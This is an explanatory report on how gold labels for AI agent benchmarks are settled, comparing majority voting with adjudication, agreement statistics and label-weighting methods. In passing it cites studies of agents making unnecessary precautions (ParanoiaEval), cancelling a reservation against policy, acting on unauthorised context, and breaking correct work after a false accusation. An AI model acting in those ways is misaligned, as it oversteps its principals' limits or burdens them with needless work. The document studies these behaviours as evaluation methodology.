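# Adjudicated gold labels and majority voting in evaluation datasets for AI agents

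## Gold labels and the two ways to settle a disagreement

An evaluation dataset, or benchmark, is a set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure how well an AI system works. When the system is an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a file search or a booking system, each item usually includes a written task, the source material the agent may consult, and an expected result that people set in advance. The gold label is the final label or answer that researchers use to score systems.

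Gold labels start as the opinions of annotators, who first label the items independently. Their answers, called raw labels, do not always match. To get one gold label per item, a builder can take the most common raw label or have somebody go back to the source material and decide. The two procedures sometimes give different gold labels for the same item, and then an agent's score depends on which procedure the builder chose.

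### What a dataset for agents contains

*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contains 581 questions about the files on personal computers. It stores each gold answer with the smallest set of files that supports it, a step-by-step rationale, and evidence links to the supporting page, passage or timestamp.

For other agents, which change things, the expected result is an end state. In tau2-bench, an agent serves airline or shop customers and reads and writes a database under a written policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer who asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The gold state is a database in which the reservation is still active, so an agent that cancels it fails, however smoothly the conversation went. Graders often compute the gold state by replaying a list of gold actions through the same environment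 the agent used, as *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes. One wrong action in that list can therefore give every agent the wrong target.

Some datasets also hold labelled runs, which are records of what an agent did with human verdicts attached. Im had two annotators label 120 tau2-bench runs on whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it kept to the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Researchers can use labels like these to test other scoring methods, including an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to label or score an output.

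### How a wrong label becomes a wrong score

A scoring program only compares the agent's result with the gold label, so a mistake in the label carries over into the score. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. One task, for example, described a column only as "the GNP growth rate of the country". The agent computed a decimal fraction, 0.0441 for Aruba, while the gold answer was the percentage, 4.41. All 178 of the agent's values were exactly 100 times smaller than the gold values, so the scoring program marked the column wrong even though the agent's formula was right. The re-examination attributed 33.0% of all column mismatches to the benchmark rather than the agent.

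An agent can also get credit for a wrong answer when the gold label contains the same error. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks in which a system turns a question into a database query. One question asked about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the annotators' query used a column that includes kindergarten. An agent that correctly excludes kindergarten can lose the point, while one that repeats the annotators' mistake keeps it.

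Simple arithmetic shows the effect on a whole dataset of yes/no items. If a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong, and an agent is truly right on a share *a* of the items, independently of where the label errors fall, its expected score is

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 10% of the labels wrong, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. The agents stay in the correct order only because the formula assumes that label errors affect all agents equally.

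*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports that a defect in an agent benchmark's grading wrongly passed 1,244 of 4,320 runs and wrongly failed none. Correcting the labels cut the pooled pass rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' pass rates fell by 24.0 to 33.6 points, and a different agent ranked first. The error came from the grading code rather than an annotator's judgement, but a wrong label does the same damage in either case.

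### Counting labels or reopening the source

A majority vote takes the label that most annotators chose, and nobody reviews the item again. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call tools and work with images, three annotators judged 100 recorded runs, and the verdict shared by at least two became the reference label. Three people choosing between "pass" and "fail" always produce a majority. With more labels or an even number of annotators, ties can occur, and the builder needs another rule to break them.

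Adjudication settles a disagreement by re-examining the item and its source material. The adjudicator is the person or panel that makes the decision.

In an invented example, a tenant's folder holds a lease and an amendment that both parties signed eight months later. The question is how many days' notice the tenant must give before moving out. Two annotators find the notice clause in the lease and answer 60. The third also opens the amendment, which shortens the notice period to 30 days, and answers 30. A majority vote makes 60 the gold label, so any agent that correctly answers 30 is marked wrong. An adjudicator opens both documents, checks the dates and signatures, sets the gold label to 30, and records a link to the amendment as evidence.

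The lone annotator could just as well have been the careless one. If the amendment had concerned only the landlord's notice, the adjudicator would have confirmed 60, the same label as the vote, with more work. The builder would still have benefited, because anyone could check the label against the clause.

Builders organise adjudication in three main ways. One is to call in a third reviewer. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, the third expert receives both annotators' rationales and the original evidence. Yang and colleagues rejected automatic voting for HippoCamp and also send conflicts to an additional reviewer. This reviewer needs to check the source, because choosing between the two labels without doing so only adds a third vote.

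A senior expert can instead make the decision. For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about gaps in descriptions of research ideas, a senior annotator with machine-learning research experience read the item, both annotations and the relevant source evidence, then set the final labels. This suits items where the difficulty is technical, but any blind spot the expert has goes directly into the gold labels.

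The annotators can also discuss the item until they agree. Im's two annotators disagreed on 80 labels across 62 of their 120 runs. They resolved every disagreement by discussing the evidence in a meeting, with a written justification for each final label. Discussion brings out what each person saw in the record. Its weakness is that people are reviewing their own earlier answers, and the more confident or better-placed person may prevail. One of Im's two annotators was the study's author.

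All three arrangements can produce a label that no annotator gave, which a vote cannot do. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) describes 14 disagreements between two annotators who labelled each failure type in recorded runs on a finance benchmark as present, absent or unknown. Voting would have settled none of them, because each was a tie. Human adjudication against the original runs supported the primary annotator 11 times, the secondary annotator twice and neither once. Fourteen disagreements are too few to show much about how often both annotators are wrong elsewhere.

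Many projects combine the two procedures. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents act under risk, three annotators agreed unanimously on 165 of the retained items, split two to one on 67, and gave three different labels on 11. Reviewers then decided the unresolved cases. This saves much reviewing time, but it treats a two-to-one split as resolved, so the lease item would keep its wrong answer without a reviewer seeing it.

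Papers don't use the word "adjudication" consistently. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of labelled arguments, uses it for a majority vote among twelve annotators, with a designated adjudicator for the 107 ties. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, use it for any method of turning several labels into one. "Adjudicated labels" in a paper may therefore be only the result of counting votes. In this report, adjudication always means going back to the source material.

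### Measuring how far annotators agree

Before settling disagreements, dataset builders usually measure how often annotators disagree. Percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label, is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high. If nearly every item deserves a "yes", two annotators can agree almost all the time by answering "yes" without reading anything.

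Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *A*, with the agreement expected by chance, *E*, which is what two annotators would reach if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 170 of 200 items, or 85%. If both say "yes" 80% of the time, they would both say "yes" by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both say "no" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. *E* is then 0.68, and kappa is 0.17 / 0.32, about 0.53. If both instead say "yes" half the time, *E* is 0.50 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

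| 200 items, 85% agreement | Each says "yes" 80% of the time | Each says "yes" 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 145 | 85 |
| Both say "no" | 25 | 85 |
| They differ | 30 | 30 |
| Chance agreement *E* | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The difference comes from the "no" items. In the 80% column, at least one annotator said "no" on 55 items, and both did on only 25 of those. In the 50% column, both said "no" on 85 out of 115. The annotators in the 80% column agreed much less often about which items were "no", but this can't be seen from percentage agreement.

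Im's study contains both situations. On task correctness, the annotators agreed on 84.2% of runs and kappa was 0.686, close to the balanced case. On policy compliance, they first agreed on 65.0%. They then met, fixed a clearer criterion and labelled the runs again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was only 0.306. Both annotators had started to answer "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement to about 0.63 (calculated from the kappa formula). The gap is wider in *MM-ToolSandBox*, where a person and an LLM judge that looked for failures by the simulated user agreed on 77% of runs, with a kappa of 0.142. The person passed 90 of the 100 runs, so a judge that passed every run would have had 90% agreement and a kappa of zero.

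Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It extends the same idea to any number of annotators, to items that some of them skipped, and to ordered or numerical labels as well as categories. Researchers often call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Klie and colleagues point out that these boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation.

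High agreement shows that different people given the same instructions do the same thing, not that their labels are correct. If only the two annotators who stopped at the lease had labelled the invented item, they would have agreed on a wrong gold label, and no disagreement would have alerted anyone to the error.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found this pattern in chatbot answers to medical questions. Pairs of first-pass annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether a section contained a factual error, but alpha was only about 0.15 because nearly all the agreement was on "no error". The researchers then sent 834 sections to adjudicators, many of which only an LLM judge had flagged. In about 70% of the comparisons on those sections, a first-pass annotator had accepted something that a medical expert called an error. This rate can't be generalized to the whole dataset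 because most of the adjudicated sections were already under suspicion, but it does show that annotators can miss the same error.

### What dataset builders have reported

The best-known count of these practices is now dated, as it draws on a list of publications from November 2022. Klie and colleagues collected 591 publications from that list that introduced text datasets, and 314 of them mentioned human annotation or validation. Among the publications that had to combine several labels into one, 34% reported majority voting and 14% reported manual adjudication. Two publications used a statistical model that gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. In 46%, the method was unclear or missing.

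One researcher coded all the papers, in repeated passes. The sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues expect their findings to be too favourable. It also covers text datasets in general, not agent benchmarks. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to account for the 46%. That figure also limits what we can conclude from the other two, because nobody knows how the unreported cases would divide.

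A later and larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. It had separate categories for majority vote, third annotator, expert adjudication and consensus discussion. Reporting had improved overall, but papers still often left out details such as adjudication, and those that used people to evaluate a model's output documented their quality controls less well than those that built a dataset. To test the language model, the researchers first coded 72 tasks by hand. When two of them coded how the same paper had settled disagreements, their answers differed about one time in five.

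## What a majority vote assumes and when it is enough

Majority voting works because independent mistakes tend to fall on different items. If one annotator misreads a date and the other two read it correctly, the vote removes the mistake. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if jurors err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows, but annotators can fail to meet either condition.

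### The arithmetic of three votes

Take a yes/no item and three annotators, each right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are. The second case can happen in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). Together:

P(vote is right) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

| Accuracy of each annotator | Accuracy of a vote of three |
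|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.993 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 |

When annotators have an accuracy of 0.8, voting cuts the error rate roughly in half. At 0.6 it barely helps, and at 0.4 it does worse than a single annotator. Even careful annotators can fall below one half, because a question with a trap in it, such as the lease with a later amendment, can mislead most of them.

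With two annotators, a majority vote cannot resolve disagreements, because every disagreement is a tie. With *p* = 0.8, they agree on the right label 64% of the time, agree on the wrong one 4% of the time, and disagree the other 32%. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives an accuracy of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, the same as one annotator's, and this holds for any *p*. The second annotator is still useful because the disagreements show which items need attention. When the two agree, their label is right 94% of the time.

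The formula also treats every item as equally hard. Suppose annotators are always right on half the items and right 60% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 0.8, but the vote's accuracy is only (1 + 0.648) / 2 = 0.824. More generally, Dorner and Hardt (2024) show in *Don't Label Twice* that if annotators beat chance on every item, putting their average accuracy into the formula can only overestimate the vote's accuracy. In the extreme case, where everyone labels some items correctly and everyone mislabels the rest, voting adds nothing.

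### When annotators make the same mistake

Annotators who follow the same guidelines and stop reading at the same page don't make mistakes independently. Suppose they all give the same wrong answer on one item in ten and are each right on 89% of the others, for an average accuracy of 0.8. A vote of three is then right 87% of the time, compared with 89.6% if all errors were independent. Adding annotators can't raise the vote's accuracy above 90%, whereas with independent errors it would approach 100%.

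Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost of shared errors with LLM judges in place of people. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A label counted as an error if it differed from the majority label of 100 human annotators. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

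effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so a builder who accepted every unanimous label would accept about 29 wrong ones. On two other datasets, the panel scored 14.0 and 7.6 points below the estimate for independent judges, and the best single judge beat the panel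 on both.

Human annotators' errors overlapped less, and Kohli gives them 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three datasets. The comparison somewhat favors them, because the reference label was the majority vote of people, so a misreading that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

### Errors that are easy to miss

An annotator can be accurate over a whole dataset but very inaccurate on the important items. Suppose annotators are checking answers for mistakes, and each spots a real mistake 21% of the time, a rate that comes from a medical study. On the answers that contain a mistake, *p* is 0.21, so a majority vote of three annotators catches 3(0.21)² − 2(0.21)³ = 0.114, or about 11%. One annotator would catch nearly twice as many. If the builder instead sends an answer to review whenever any of the three flags it, 1 − 0.79³ = 0.507, or about 51%, of the answers with mistakes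 reach a reviewer.

Both figures assume that annotators miss mistakes independently. If they all missed exactly the same ones, both procedures would catch 21%.

Reviewing every flag takes more work because annotators also flag answers that are fine. The table assumes that each annotator does so 5% of the time.

| 1,000 answers, 100 with a mistake | One annotator | Vote of three | Review every flag from three |
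|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes flagged | 21 | 11 | 51 |
| Sound answers flagged | 45 | 7 | 128 |
| Answers to review | none | none | 179 |
| Accuracy without review | 87.6% | 90.5% | – |

The vote has higher overall accuracy than one annotator but finds about half as many mistakes. Even an annotator who never flagged anything would score 90% on accuracy. Reviewing every flagged answer takes 179 reviews, less than a fifth of the work of reviewing everything, though most of the flagged answers are sound. This review works only if the reviewer recognises a mistake when somebody points to it, and it misses the 49 mistakes that nobody flagged.

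### Giving better annotators more weight

A plain majority vote counts careless and careful annotators equally. A builder who knew each annotator's accuracy could weight their votes, but measuring accuracy seems to require the true labels, which the builder is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), working on errors in patient records, described a way to estimate accuracy without true labels in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*.

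Their method can start from the majority labels. It compares each annotator's answers with those labels and estimates how often that person answers "yes" when the true label is "yes", and how often when it is "no". It uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, so more accurate annotators count for more. The new probabilities give better estimates of these rates, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

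Suppose the method has arrived at an accuracy of 0.6 for two annotators and 0.95 for a third, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. The first two say "yes" and the third says "no". If the true label is "yes", the probability of seeing these three answers is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018. If it is "no", the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. So:

P(yes) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.152) ≈ 0.11

A majority vote would have made "yes" the gold label. Eight annotators with accuracy 0.6 would all have to say "yes" to outweigh the one with accuracy 0.95. How common each label is also matters. If the correct label were "yes" for 95% of items, the same three answers would give "yes" a probability of 0.69.

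The method estimates all of this from which annotators agree with each other. It doesn't use the source material, so it cannot distinguish a correct consensus from a shared misreading. If two annotators habitually read only the lease while the third also reads the amendments, the two will keep agreeing. The method will then rate them as accurate and the third as unreliable, and more labels from the same people will only strengthen that conclusion. It also assumes that every item has one true label, so it produces a probability of "yes" even when the source leaves the question open.

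Labels from two annotators are not enough to estimate how often each one is wrong, even when their errors are independent. For yes/no items, the labels give three independent frequencies: how often both annotators say "yes", how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. But the model has five unknowns, which are how common "yes" is and two error rates per annotator. A third annotator brings the count to seven frequencies and seven unknowns, which leaves no spare data to test whether the errors really are independent. A mirror-image solution, in which the annotators are usually wrong, also fits the labels equally well, and it can be ruled out only by assuming that annotators mostly beat chance.

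A dataset builder can add outside information by including items that somebody has checked against the source. Those checks need to be right. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical observers, warn that assuming a senior clinician makes no errors will bias the error rates estimated for everyone else. Weighting the votes also can't do much once most annotators share the same errors. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting on the LLM panels, and these methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

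### Graded credit and stable rankings

Dawid and Skene's method produces probabilities, which a builder would normally turn into one label per item. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, leave out that last step. In their setting, an item is one agent's response, and several annotators grade it as incorrect, partially correct or correct. After estimating the probability of each grade, they give the response its expected credit:

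credit = Σ P(grade) × value of the grade

If the possible labels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, a response whose labels have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.65 credit. With a hard label, the same response would count as correct and get 1. An agent's score is its average credit across responses.

The purpose is to stop rankings from changing with the choice of annotators. Bonagiri and colleagues measure this by ranking the agents with all the annotators, ranking them again with a random subset of a fixed size, and correlating the two rankings using Kendall's tau-b. This correlation compares the order of every pair of agents and equals 1 when the two rankings match. A method's ranking stability is the average correlation over all such subsets, so a stability of 1 means that leaving out annotators never changes the order.

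The paper's first proposition states that if even one item's majority label depends on a single vote, majority voting has an expected stability below 1. The argument is that some subsets will leave out the deciding annotator, which will flip the label and change the agent's score. But the proof sketch also requires the agents' scores to be close enough for the flip to change their order, a condition the proposition omits. If one agent scores 90% and another 50% on 100 items each, one flipped label changes a score by one point and the ranking stays the same. So the proposition applies when scores are close, which is when people tend to argue about rankings.

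According to a second proposition, with graded credit, the scores from all annotators and from a subset converge as the number of items grows, so the rankings will match unless agents are truly tied. This holds only if the model of annotators is correct, including its assumption that they err independently once the true grade is fixed. Shared misreadings break that assumption and can produce a perfectly stable but wrong ranking, because every subset of annotators repeats the same error.

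Graded credit was usually more accurate than voting in simulations, where the true grades are known. The error columns below give the mean squared error of agents' scores, multiplied by 1,000.

| Simulated setting | Error, majority vote | Error, Dawid–Skene | Error, STABLEVAL | Ranking accuracy, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 | 99.2%, 99.2%, 99.6% |
| 5 labels per item | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 | 99.8%, 99.9%, 99.9% |
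| 9 labels per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 100%, 99.8%, 99.9% |
| 40% of annotators adversarial | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 | 98.8%, 99.7%, 99.8% |

With three labels per item, which is common in practice, STABLEVAL's scores were further from the truth than the majority vote's. Dawid and Skene's method had the smallest error in every row. The rankings hardly differed, even when 40% of the annotators were adversarial.

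The results on real data are similarly mixed. Graded credit helped most clearly on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, where 65 annotators judged six models and agreed unanimously on only 16.6% of responses. When Bonagiri and colleagues varied the annotators, a model's rank had an average standard deviation of 0.259 under voting and 0.197 under graded credit. But with all the annotators included, the two methods ranked the six models identically. On ConvAbuse and QAGS, which each compare two systems, the rankings didn't change under any method. On a set of 39 medical summaries with two annotators, graded credit was slightly less stable than voting. These results support using graded credit when there are many annotators who often disagree, but give little reason to replace a majority vote of three annotators.

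### The case for voting

Majority voting is inexpensive and repeatable. Anyone with the raw labels can recompute the vote and get the same gold labels, whereas a second adjudicator might decide differently from the first. Voting also prevents one annotator's odd reading, or personal interest in the result, from setting a gold label unless somebody else votes the same way.

Majority voting works best for large numbers of items with clear categories, such as whether a message asks for a refund. Suppose three independent annotators, each right 95% of the time, label 100,000 such messages. They will disagree on about 14,250 of them, and the vote will get about 710 of those wrong. An adjudicator who never erred would have to review about 20 disagreements for each label corrected. Few projects would find that worthwhile unless the errors were concentrated in an important category.

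A builder who only wants to know which of two systems is better may not need even a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt study comparisons between two systems that answer yes/no questions, using a fixed number of labels. They prove that, if that number is large enough, one label on each of many items identifies the better system more reliably than several votes on fewer items. Label errors shrink the expected gap between the systems by a factor of 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the accuracy of the labels. At *q* = 0.8, a vote of three raises that factor from 0.6 to 0.792, making the gap 1.32 times as large. Using the same labels on three times as many items helps more, because it reduces random variation by a factor of √3, about 1.73. Three votes can enlarge the gap by a factor of at most 1.5, even when annotators are barely better than chance.

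The theorem covers the ranking of systems, not their scores, which will be lower when each item has a single noisy label. Its conclusion can also fail if label errors systematically favour the worse system or if new items are expensive. Expense matters for agent datasets because a new item may need its own folder of files or a working database. Adding two more labels to an existing item costs little by comparison.

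Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied a similar trade-off for questions on which people disagree (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025, *Forest vs Tree*). They simulated ways of dividing a budget between items and annotators per item, based on five existing sets of labels about toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations, offensive text and job-related tweets. In each simulation, they checked whether a statistical test could distinguish a system that answered as the annotators did from a slightly worse one.

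When systems were scored against the most common human label, one or two annotators per item worked best in four of the five datasets. The fifth, which had twelve categories, needed 100. In one illustration with a total of 2,500 labels, the better system came out ahead in 86% of simulations with one annotator on each of 2,500 items, 70% with five annotators on 500 items, and 41% with 100 annotators on 25 items. When the score instead compared the whole spread of a system's answers with the spread of human answers, which some researchers preserve on principle, the best number was between 40 and 240 annotators per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that builders should use more items to measure agreement with the majority and more annotators per item, often over ten, to capture the range of opinion. They add that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the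 split between items and annotators suits the measure.

Later work by some of the same researchers makes the first half of that advice less certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real labels instead of drawing them from fitted distributions. Where the data allowed, they also accounted for the same person labelling many items, since someone strict about one comment may be strict about the next. For toxic comments, keeping batches of annotators together raised the budget needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500. One annotator per item was still best for those comments, but the best number for accuracy was 40 for the chatbot conversations and 100 for the offensive text.

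Both papers rely on simulations, and mostly on questions where the gold label is whatever people think. For the lease, adding 50 more annotators would only measure how many people overlook an amendment.

### Voting first and adjudicating the rest

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination of voting and adjudication as AURA-Eval. It tests whether agents act on information they have no authority to use, such as an old note that gives a different recipient for an email. For each tool choice or argument, an annotator sorts eight pieces of context into four categories: "valid" (the source has authority over the decision and supports the correct action), "invalid" (the source lacks authority and points to a competing action), "neutral" and "excluded".

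Liao and colleagues labelled the whole dataset. Three outside annotators then independently relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. A majority vote settled 2,394 of the 2,400 labels, and Liao and colleagues adjudicated the other six, on which no two annotators agreed. All three annotators agreed on 67.1% of the labels (kappa 0.608), so a two-to-one vote settled roughly 780 labels, which nobody then reviewed.

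The resulting consensus matched Liao and colleagues' own labels 78.9% of the time, leaving about 500 differences. Agreement was 83.6% on tasks they had written, 75.0% on tasks adapted from tau2-bench, and 73.3% on tasks from a function-calling benchmark. They don't treat these percentages as accuracy, since either set of labels could be wrong. They kept their own labels for the main analyses and repeated a secondary analysis with the consensus labels, which gave the same overall pattern. Determining which label was right in the roughly 500 cases would require re-examining the items, but their procedure called for adjudication only when all three outside annotators disagreed with one another.

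## Running an adjudication step by step

Adjudication starts with the first-pass labels, because the adjudicator depends on what the annotators wrote down. If their only record for the lease question is "60", "60" and "30", the adjudicator has to search the tenant's folder from the beginning, but if each annotator also noted the clause they relied on, the adjudicator can open two documents and compare them.

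### Labels with evidence

Each annotator labels the items alone and records an answer, an evidence link and a short reason. In HippoCamp, a benchmark of questions about personal files, Yang and colleagues include only the links needed to justify the answer. A short list is quick to check, but it doesn't show what an annotator overlooked. For example, if an annotator links only to a lease, a reviewer can't tell whether they read the amendment and dismissed it or never opened it. A log of the documents each annotator opened would show which happened.

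HippoCamp's annotators came from the groups who contributed the files. They know how the files are organised and what the owner might ask, but they may also know things that aren't in the files. Reviewers therefore check that each question makes sense in the released, anonymised folder and that the linked evidence is enough to justify the answer.

Labelling with evidence takes time. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two doctors checked statements about medical treatments. For 129 statements from AI agents' answers, they decided whether a published review of the evidence supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. For another 119, taken from the reviews' own conclusions, they decided whether an agent's answer covered the statement. They added supporting excerpts and a short justification, and reported spending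 about six minutes per statement. That figure depends on batching, since the doctors checked up to ten statements against the same review before moving on. Batching saves reading time, but a doctor who misreads a review may repeat the mistake across the batch.

Annotators also need a fixed guideline. Im's two annotators practised on one customer-service run from outside the sample before the guideline was finalised. It required them to judge only from the policy and the evidence in front of them, not from what agents usually do. They first checked what the policy permitted, then whether its conditions were met, and only then what the agent had done.

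### What to hide from annotators

Annotators shouldn't see each other's labels, because someone who sees "60" may start looking for reasons to agree. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, one physician instead gave a judgement and another then checked and corrected it. This needs no third person, and the checker has a specific claim to test. But it produces no agreement rate, since the checker never gives an independent label. The project therefore had two physicians label each of 1,000 examples without seeing each other's answers. Both still saw the same labels proposed by a computer system, so part of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestion.

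System outputs also need to be hidden from annotators. Im was testing four automatic scoring methods against human labels, so the annotators saw none of the methods' verdicts. If they had seen a method's verdict and leaned towards it, the method would have looked more accurate than it was. They also didn't see the benchmark's gold answer, which model the agent used, or which safeguards were switched on. They saw the policy, the customer's situation, the full transcript, and every tool call that changed data, with its result. Jung and colleagues hid whether a statement came from an AI agent or a published review, in case the doctors judged AI statements more harshly.

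Somebody should check that the annotators' material is complete. While preparing the files for his annotators, Im found that some tool results had been cut short, so he regenerated every file. If he hadn't, both annotators could have agreed on a label that the missing text contradicted.

### Agreeing on the criteria

Before settling individual disagreements, the builder should check how much annotators agree on each question. If annotators are applying different criteria, one decision about the guideline can replace dozens of decisions about items. Im asked three yes/no questions about each of 120 runs.

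| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Runs in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the task correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 | 19 |
| Did it keep to the policy? (first round) | 65.0% | 0.317 | 42 |
| Did it keep to the policy? (after a meeting) | 74.2% | 0.306 | 31 |
| Was it right to change the database or leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.477 | 30 |

Im had planned that if agreement was low, the annotators would meet once to align their criteria and then relabel once, independently, rather than relabel repeatedly until agreement looked good. At the meeting, they decided that a run complies with the policy if its final state does, even if the agent made and corrected a mistake along the way.

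Kappa didn't improve, but Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to one answer dominating, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. The results differed because the annotators now agreed on many compliant runs but still disagreed about which runs broke the policy. The published figures imply that after the meeting one annotator called 37 runs non-compliant and the other 20, and that they agreed on only 13 of these.

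The new criterion also changed what the label means. An agent that breaks the policy and then repairs the damage now passes, which may be wrong for a builder who wants to count violations.

Jung and colleagues also revised their guidelines after a first round, but tested them on new statements. Agreement rose from 64.0% to 72.2% on whether the review supported a statement, and from 78.3% to 86.3% on whether an agent's answer covered a statement. Each increase is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Testing on new statements is still better, because annotators who relabel old ones may remember them.

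### Which items to adjudicate

The simplest rule is to adjudicate every item with conflicting labels, as both Yang and colleagues and Im do. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader rule. It studies unnecessary precautions by coding agents, such as backing up files that version control already protects. Two experts label each run without seeing each other's decisions or an LLM judge's prediction, and list every unnecessary action with its location in the record. They return to the evidence if their labels, listed actions or cited evidence differ.

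The broader rule catches answers that are right for the wrong reason. Two annotators might both answer 30 to the lease question, one from the signed amendment and the other from an email in which the landlord only proposed 30 days. The gold label would be correct, but if it were linked to the email, an agent that cited the amendment could lose points. Comparing evidence takes more time, so it makes most sense when the benchmark also scores an agent's sources.

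Builders also need a rule for annotators who decline to answer. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. When only one of them answered, a senior haematologist checked that answer against the record. When neither answered, the item was dropped without adjudication. Dropping these items saves the specialist's time, but it can remove difficult questions that a specialist could have answered. It also removes questions whose correct answer is that the record lacks the information.

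None of these rules finds an error that every annotator missed, so Cecil and Freedman added passages flagged by an LLM judge. Of the 834 passages they sent to adjudicators, 402 came from disagreements between annotators and 389 from the LLM judge alone. Another 35 contained planted errors that nobody had found, and in the last eight, annotators had found an error that the LLM judge missed.

The flags nearly doubled the work, but they helped find errors. Measured against the medical experts' decisions, the LLM judge found 71% of the known errors, compared with 21% for a single annotator. The judge's rate for all errors is probably lower than 71%, because errors that nobody flagged weren't counted. Using flags also risks producing a dataset that mostly contains the kinds of errors one model detects, which matters if related models will later be scored on it.

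### Choosing the adjudicator

HippoCamp's additional reviewer re-examines the source files, the evidence links and the task specification. Yang and colleagues consider this especially important for questions about a user's habits and for legal and financial items, where a plausible answer can miss a controlling clause, a numerical limit or an exception. A reviewer who doesn't know to look for the exception may miss it too, but the protocol doesn't specify what training the reviewer needs.

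In Jung and colleagues' study, the two annotators disagreed on about 40 of the 129 statements in one task and 20 of the 119 in the other. The annotators discussed the first-round disagreements, and a third doctor independently decided whatever remained. This doctor had no earlier answer to defend, but had to read each source from scratch.

In ParanoiaEval, the two experts who labelled a run settle their own disagreements. They reopen the run and its answer card, which lists the work the task requires and the precautions it makes unnecessary, and talk until they agree. The experts already know the run, which helps when it contains many commands and edits. They didn't build or validate the tasks, so they aren't defending their own design. In describing the procedure, Luo and colleagues don't report how many labels the experts settled this way.

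Discussing a dispute jointly can take more working time than giving it to a third person. If the dispute takes ten minutes to settle either way, two people use 20 minutes of working time and a third person uses ten. The third person saves time unless having to read the source afresh makes them take at least twice as long.

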